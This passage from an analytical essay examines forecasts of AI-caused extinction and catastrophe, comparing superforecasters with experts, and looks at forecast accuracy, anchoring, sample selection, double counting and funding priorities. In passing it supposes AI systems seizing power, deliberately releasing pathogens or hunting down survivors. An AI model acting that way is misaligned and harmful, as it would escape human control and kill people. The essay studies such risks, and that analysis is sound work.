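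The groups also had different worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group thought of the large animals that died out after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the results suggested that the worried group had to rely on such arguments, since anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory to explain it. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so one that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records deserves suspicion.

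*Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, also finds that the two sides differ mainly about causes and predictions, and less about moral values. Evidence could in principle settle such a dispute, although much of it may arrive too late to be useful.

### Which forecasts came true

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to AI achievements that later occurred.

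| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts did better, but they too thought each of these results would probably not happen.

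The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. A general tendency to expect rapid progress could explain both results, even if the experts had no special insight into AI.

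Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than continuing the trend.

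The "no change" formula scored well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. It would also predict every year that humanity will survive, and it would be correct every year until extinction happened. Good scores on such questions are therefore weak evidence of who is right about extinction.

The institute also compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-range risk and found correlations close to zero. Karger had expected an unclear result, because a curve that will soon rise steeply can look flat at first.

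More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%.

### Forecasts since 2025

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff at leading AI companies.

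In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical problems, of which people had solved only one. In September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids flow.

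The experts were right that a solution would probably come, but it came surprisingly soon. Spreading their 60% at a constant rate until the end of 2040 gives about a 7% chance of a solution by September 2026. Anyone who expected AI to improve over time should have given an even lower figure for the first year. This is only one question, but it continues the pattern of the tournament, in which experts expected more from AI than superforecasters did and still expected too little.

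Experts and superforecasters now largely agree about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of both groups from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as AI that can outperform nearly all professionals at almost all their non-physical work at a reasonable cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panel members would agree AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

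Experts see a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is half of the 80% chance. The year by which they see an even chance is several years later, though readers could easily mistake 2050 for that year.

In 2022, the superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. The definitions have since changed, so the dates are not comparable, but the superforecasters no longer expect it later than the experts do. They also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability in 2028, while the experts expect this in 2030.

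LEAP also asked the same people in 2025 and 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that compares it with earlier technologies. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap. The groups seem to have moved closer on this question after nine months of AI news than they did on risk after four months of argument. This fits what the sceptics said in 2023, that theoretical arguments did not impress them but real demonstrations could change their minds.

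### "Superforecasters are accurate, so trust their low number"

Superforecasters have earned some trust by predicting political events accurately for years. They have little to lose by changing their minds about AI, while some of the worried experts have built careers on the danger. Participants who were better at predicting other people's views also tended to give lower risk estimates. Among the top fifth on this skill, the median estimate of the probability of extinction by AI was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts.

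Those figures come from only 16 superforecasters and five experts. Hadshar explains that the superforecasters scored better overall because they were good at predicting what other superforecasters would say, as they belong to a small community that often discusses forecasts. They were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say.

Superforecasters earned their record on questions unlike those about extinction. Karger notes that most research on forecasting concerns events with a probability between 20% and 80%. On the tournament's short-range questions, superforecasters were no more accurate than experts. If humanity survives to 2030, that will not show whose extinction estimates were better, because both groups considered survival almost certain. Superforecasters gave it a 99.9999% chance and AI experts gave it 99.98%.

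A commenter on the tournament pointed out that Samotsvety, a successful forecasting team, and the forecasting site Metaculus both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that this sample was small and possibly biased, but it is still a reason to doubt that forecasting skill leads to a low estimate. The superforecasters' record is a good reason to take their doubts seriously, but it cannot confirm their estimate of 0.38%.

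### "They missed AI progress, so their risk number is too low"

This argument has some force. The superforecasters gave lower probabilities than the experts to all four AI results. Multiplying the ratios between the two groups' probabilities makes the four results together about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts. That would be strong evidence if the results were independent, but one general improvement in language models could have produced most of them. A fairer figure is probably closer to the ratio for a single result, which ranges from about two to four. People who assume that the world changes slowly may also underestimate how quickly a danger could develop.

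But a system can be more capable than expected without being more likely to kill everyone. The follow-up survey gives a rough idea of how much the mistake matters. When superforecasters supposed that AGI would arrive by 2070, they raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.225% to 1%. If they now thought AGI had a 60% chance of arriving by then, and still put the risk if it did at 1%, their overall estimate would be at least 0.6%. That is almost three times their old figure but less than a third of the 2% that AI experts gave in the same survey.

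The experts also underestimated AI progress, so anyone who raises the superforecasters' risk estimate to correct for this error should raise the experts' estimate too, though by less. Participants' accuracy was not linked to how worried they were, which is another reason to keep the correction modest. The superforecasters would probably have given a higher figure in 2022 if they had foreseen the progress since, but their mistake does not show that the experts' figure is right.

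### "Experts know AI, so defer to them"

AI experts were better than superforecasters at predicting what AI would achieve, and in a fast-changing field the people closest to the research may notice things that outsiders miss. The experts do not seem to exaggerate every danger, since they and the superforecasters gave almost the same estimate for the risk of extinction from natural causes.

Whether AI could kill everyone depends on how AI works, but also on biology, weapons, supply chains and how governments respond. An AI researcher may know less about those other subjects than a superforecaster who has spent weeks reading about them.

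"AI expert" also covers people with very different knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* finds that many experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas are the least worried. Its survey does not show whether learning about the ideas makes people worry or whether worried people are more likely to learn about them. The finding still makes the calm of many AI researchers less reassuring, because some of them may never have considered the case for concern.

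Deferring to those who know most about AI safety may lead us to overestimate the risk, since people seldom spend their careers on a danger they think is negligible. The XPT's experts had also volunteered for a long project about catastrophes, and many had links to effective altruism. In LEAP, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists made similar forecasts of AI progress, so technical knowledge alone seems to make little difference even to these forecasts.

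Outsiders have good reason to give AI experts more weight than superforecasters on what AI will soon be able to do. The case for doing so on the risk of extinction from AI is much weaker, and it depends on which experts and which part of the argument are being considered.

### Using both estimates

Karger recommends trying both groups' forecasts to see whether a decision changes. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to assess whether faster scientific progress is worth the dangers it may bring. The answer depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used, so anyone relying on it should treat it as uncertain.

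Other decisions are less sensitive to this disagreement. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear war slightly ahead only when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the risks, and only in the survey after the tournament.

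The ranking of AI above natural risks also depends fairly little on which group's forecast is used. Both groups' medians for AI are above the lower of the two ceilings on natural extinction risk, which is 0.09% for the period to 2100, based on humanity's survival so far. The superforecasters' 0.38% is below the higher, more conservative ceiling of 0.56%, but someone who gave the experts' 3% a 10% chance of being right and the superforecasters' figure a 90% chance would get 0.64%.

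That calculation assumes one of the groups is right. Karger warns against assuming this, because the true risk could be higher or lower than both estimates. If both were ten times too high, the combined figure would be 0.064%, which is below even the lower ceiling.

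## How the question asked changes the ranking

The same forecasters can rank the same risks in opposite orders, depending on the question. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years) by 2100. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. Hadshar gives their median estimates for each hazard.

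| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| All causes (a separate question) | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

These answers are consistent. They imply that roughly one AI catastrophe in six would kill everyone, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54. The ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to any one forecaster's beliefs, but it fits the argument that an AI system with goals could hunt down survivors and a nuclear war would not. The two kinds of pathogen also change order, since natural ones are slightly more likely to cause a catastrophe but engineered ones are more than five times as likely to cause extinction.

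The ranking also depends on the date. The superforecasters rated nuclear weapons ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but AI three times as likely as nuclear weapons to do so by 2050. Hadshar overstates AI's lead in 2050 and 2100 by describing it as roughly an order of magnitude.

A single ranking depends on how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe that leaves survivors. On the superforecasters' figures, AI ranks above nuclear weapons if extinction is more than about seven times as bad. If only the number of deaths matters, AI ranks higher when a typical catastrophe with survivors kills fewer than about 1.1 billion people. Willis and colleagues think a nuclear war could kill billions indirectly, which would put nuclear weapons first. But they also describe a utilitarian view that counts perhaps 80 trillion people who could live in the future. On that view, extinction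 is many thousands of times as bad, so AI is far ahead.

### Where natural pandemics belong

The tournament's question about natural causes excluded natural pathogens. A reader who sees 0.05% for a catastrophe from "non-anthropogenic" causes could easily assume that the figure includes diseases like the Black Death. Adding the 1% for natural pathogens makes the natural total 21 times as high.

| What counts as natural | AI risk compared with natural risk: catastrophe | AI risk compared with natural risk: extinction |
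|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogens excluded | 43 times | 88 times |
| Natural pathogens included | 2 times | 62 times |

The superforecasters' figures therefore strongly support the claim that AI is more likely than nature to wipe out humanity, however natural pandemics are classified. They give much weaker support to the claim that AI is more likely than nature to kill a tenth of humanity.

The pathogen figures also came from a different process. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the tournament's biological results with the Forecasting Research Institute, says the organisers kept these two questions out of the main debate because they worried that participants might reveal dangerous ideas. Participants instead answered the questions in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons. The AI and nuclear forecasts followed months of discussion, so the rows of the table are not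 strictly comparable.

For smaller pandemics, the teams could at least start from history. They most often estimated that diseases killing over 1% of humanity within five years had occurred at a rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20–24% chance of one by 2100. Most forecasters then gave a lower chance because of vaccines, antibiotics and better public health. The chance of "a terrible pandemic" could therefore be nearly one in four or 1%, depending on whether the term means one that kills 1% of humanity or 10%.

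### Percentages and odds

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction by AI. Both figures lie between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The organisers then asked the same group to complete the phrase "1 in X". This time they also showed people ten known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin toss, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI.

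The first of these changes is a factor of 750,000, although the new question contained no evidence about AI or any other danger. A likely cause is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. The rare examples may have pulled answers down. Percentages may also have pulled the earlier answers up, since people mostly use them for everyday chances between 1% and 99%. The experiment changed the format and the examples together, so it cannot separate these effects. A better test would show some people rare events as percentages and others common events as odds.

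Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a further test in which the organisers removed the rarest examples. Several people then chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have been bad at judging small probabilities, or they may have meant "very unlikely" without having a number in mind.

The lower answers are not obviously better. A 1 in 15 million chance over 78 years is about 1 in 1.2 billion a year. That would make humanity about 27 times safer than the mammals with the lowest published extinction rate, even though humans also face risks they create themselves, such as nuclear war.

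The proportions changed much less than the probabilities. AI made up 40% of the public's estimate of total extinction risk when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds. This is one reason to trust people's rankings more than their probabilities, though the comparison does not show whether AI, nuclear war and pandemics would stay in the same order if the format changed.

Nobody has run the experiment on the superforecasters or the experts. A member of the institute's staff, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had well-thought-out views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect, such as a tenfold drop, would lower the AI experts' estimate from 3% to 0.3%, slightly below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

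Anchors may also have influenced participants in other ways. The background material for the AI question listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were 5%. One participant suspected that others had treated Ord's 10% as the pessimists' position and were reluctant to go higher. If so, the anchor would have lowered some estimates while raising others. The superforecasters had the same material and still gave a median far below 5%, so the list alone cannot explain the gap between the groups.

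Karger sees these problems as a reason for more research. Forecasters can practise on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings, and researchers can see which way of asking gives the most accurate answers. Early results from a few hundred people suggested some ways are better than others.

### Who answered

About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to have spent more than 200 hours on existential risk in the previous year (44% against 11%). A wider sample of specialists would probably have been less worried.

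Williams and the institute acknowledge that they recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and they expect their biological experts to be more concerned than people at an ordinary health-security conference. They also say it is unclear what a representative sample would be, since no list of such experts exists.

Dropout could have made the sample even less typical. About half of the experts (51%) left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. For the pathogen surveys, the institute checked whether dropout explained the changes between the first and second surveys by looking only at people who had completed both, and the changes remained. But this check cannot show whether the people who originally volunteered resembled the rest of their field.

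Selection can affect the ranking of risks as well as their estimated size. When AI experts estimate the risk from AI and disease experts estimate the risk from disease, the ranking can be skewed because the two groups may differ in how worried they are about everything. The disease experts put the risk of extinction from pathogens at 1.01%, 84 times the superforecasters' figure. The AI experts' figure for AI was only eight times the superforecasters'. Only seven disease experts completed the final survey, so each of their medians was one person's answer.

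Even with a fixed set of answers, the result depends on how an analyst combines them. Seven of the 163 estimates for extinction by AI were exactly zero, and six of those came from superforecasters. A zero might mean that the person thought extinction by AI was impossible, or only that it was too unlikely to be worth a number. The median hardly changes either way, but a geometric mean becomes zero if any answer is zero. Analysts often leave the zeros out for this reason, which raises the result. Replacing them instead with a yearly risk of one in a quadrillion would cut the geometric mean for AI by almost two thirds.

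One analysis left out the zeros and combined the estimates from superforecasters and experts in three ways. Its natural category again excludes pathogens.

| How the answers are combined | AI extinction risk compared with nuclear | AI extinction risk compared with natural |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 6 times | 14 times |
| Geometric mean | 6 times | 117 times |
| Median | 10 times | 201 times |

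AI ranks first and nature last in every row. The estimate for nature is highest under the arithmetic mean because a few people gave very high estimates for natural extinction.

### The 2026 forecasts

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to LEAP, the expert panel that Murphy and colleagues introduced in 2025. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability, in each of two scenarios, that AI directly causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

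| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by more than twelve for 2030 and by five for the two later dates. Many of the experts thought faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Some doubted that the death toll would ever reach a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

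In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave the same outcome a 12% chance, without assuming any particular rate of progress. LEAP recruited different people and asked a different question, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

Lowering the threshold for harm changes which group looks more worried. LEAP also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters expect such an event at least as much as experts do, although in 2022 they were much more doubtful than experts that AI would kill everyone. Calling them "sceptics" is therefore unclear without saying which outcome they doubt.

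Surveys that don't share a threshold for "catastrophic" are even harder to compare. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which people can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. The experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85% or more. LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 1% or less, even with rapid progress. The two panels very likely meant different things by "catastrophic", and the risks in the MIT study include fraud and discrimination as well as weapons.

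In February 2026, 59 AI safety leaders answered a survey before attending a summit on existential risk. Their estimates of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 were among the highest recent figures, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

| People asked | Outcome by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by AI | 0.38% |
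| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by AI | 3% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 25% |

The estimate rises eightfold between the top two rows, where different people were asked about the same outcome. It rises fourfold between the second and third rows, where the same people were asked about different outcomes. The safety leaders were different people from the 2022 experts and were asked about a different outcome, so nobody can tell how much of the gap between 3% and 25% comes from the sample. The outcome must account for some of it. One of the leaders put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

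The sample also matters, because people who think AI is safe rarely become leaders in AI safety. One critic complained that the organisers invited people partly because they shared a particular outlook, then gave them influential essays arguing for it. An organiser agreed that the event drew on people who worry about existential risk, but thought that the essays had less influence than the critic supposed and that attendees held a wide range of views.

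### Counting the same catastrophe twice

LEAP's experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. Their median estimate was 15% with rapid AI progress. The institute calculated how much of the total risk each expert attributed to AI, and the median share was about two thirds with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress.

Those shares depend on what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some of the experts argued that AI will soon play a part in every route to disaster. Others thought the main dangers would remain substantial even without AI. Two people who agree about what is likely to happen could still give different shares if one counts an AI-designed plague as an AI catastrophe and the other counts it as a disease.

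Suppose there is a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe this century, a 3% chance of an engineered pandemic and a 2% chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe by some other means. Other causes add 1%, and none of the events overlap. AI would play an essential part in a quarter of the nuclear catastrophes and a third of the pandemics.

| Rule for sorting the catastrophes | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemics | Other | Total |
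|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By what kills people | 2% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 10% |
| Under AI whenever AI was essential | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 10% |
| Both at once | 4% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 12% |

AI ranks third under the first rule and first under the second, although the facts are the same. Either rule is acceptable if the analyst applies it to every risk. The bottom row is wrong because it counts two percentage points of risk twice.

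This confusion may have occurred in the tournament. Williams reports that the experts gave a higher overall risk from pathogens than the superforecasters did, but the two groups gave fairly similar answers about laboratory leaks and biological weapons. The experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on purpose. Or one or both groups may not have checked whether their overall estimates matched their estimates for each route.

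Shares can also mislead because the estimates for individual causes may not add up to the estimate for all causes. The superforecasters' estimates for extinction from each listed cause total 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. AI's share of the risk is 81% when calculated from the total and 38% when calculated from the 1% median. Medians need not add up, and some forecasters may have included causes that the tournament did not list.

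For most decisions, it is more useful to ask how much making AI safer would reduce the total risk. Answering this doesn't require assigning each disaster to a single cause. The question also covers ways AI could reduce other risks, such as by speeding up work on vaccines, which a count of AI catastrophes leaves out. Comparing the total risk in LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios would come closer to an answer, although worlds with rapid AI progress may also differ in other ways.

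### An official comparison

In the assessment that Congress ordered in 2022, Willis and colleagues avoid most of these problems by not ranking the hazards by probability. They instead describe the likelihood and consequences of each hazard, along with the evidence, and say whether the risk is likely to change over the next decade.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
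| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
| Pandemics | No figure | Strong for more natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones | Rising |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Rising |
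| Asteroids and comets | One with global effects every 10 million years or so | Craters and telescope surveys | Steady or falling |
| Supervolcanoes | One every 15,000 years or so | Clear that they happen, limited on their global effects | Steady or falling |

The likelihood column describes different kinds of events in different rows. The volcano figure is the frequency of very large eruptions, which might or might not cause a global catastrophe, while the nuclear range is for a war of any size. Ranking the risks by these numbers would therefore be a serious mistake.

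Willis and colleagues also use a broader idea of harm than the forecasting studies. Besides deaths, they consider damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of government and the economy, and the loss of things people need for a good life, such as health and control over their surroundings. An event that killed relatively few people but brought society to a halt could count as catastrophic. This could raise AI's ranking, since they think AI could destabilise governments and infrastructure or leave people disempowered.

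In the assessment, the hazards that are steady or falling are all natural, and human activity is increasing the rest. This doesn't show which risks are larger, because a rising risk can still be smaller than a steady one.

### The largest risk and the next dollar

Even a correct ranking by size would not show where to spend money. The value of an extra dollar depends on how much it reduces the risk, which depends on what people can do about the hazard and how much others already spend on it. Suppose one hazard has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and so much money already goes into preventing it that another $100 million would remove only a thousandth of the risk. Another hazard has a 2% chance but is neglected, so the same sum would remove a hundredth of its risk. The money would cut the first risk by 0.004 percentage points and the second by 0.02, so it would do five times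 as much good if spent on the smaller one.

This may explain why the tournament's superforecasters gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000, although they thought nuclear weapons were more likely to cause a catastrophe. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded. That would also explain why they put nuclear war first when asked to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending, where no risk was more neglected than another.

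The rankings may also differ because of the questions' wording. The $10,000 question asked about avoiding "X-risk", short for existential risk, and the $50 billion question asked about avoiding catastrophic risk. The superforecasters thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction and nuclear weapons the most likely cause of catastrophe, so they may have answered each question as written. A new survey could settle this by asking about the same outcome in both questions.

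The AI safety leaders also judged the size of a risk separately from its priority. Despite their median estimate of 25%, they leaned very slightly towards spending less on preventing AI systems from seizing power (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2). They wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power (+0.78), with 43 of the 59 favouring an increase. Some may have assumed a fixed budget and others a growing one, so the small negative score is weak evidence that they wanted cuts.

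Hazards differ greatly in what people can do about them. Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to prevent a supereruption, so money for that risk must go to warnings, evacuation and replacing lost supplies. Asteroids are a much smaller threat, but telescopes can find them years in advance, and engineers are testing ways to deflect them. For AI, the assessment lists options for prevention, such as building safer systems or pausing development, but none for recovery, because the possible disasters are too uncertain to plan for.

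People who disagree about the size of a risk may still agree about what to do. Although the tournament did not cover this question, Karger suspects that the two sides of the AI debate, whose estimates differ by a factor of ten, would support many of the same policies, such as making developers legally liable for harm.
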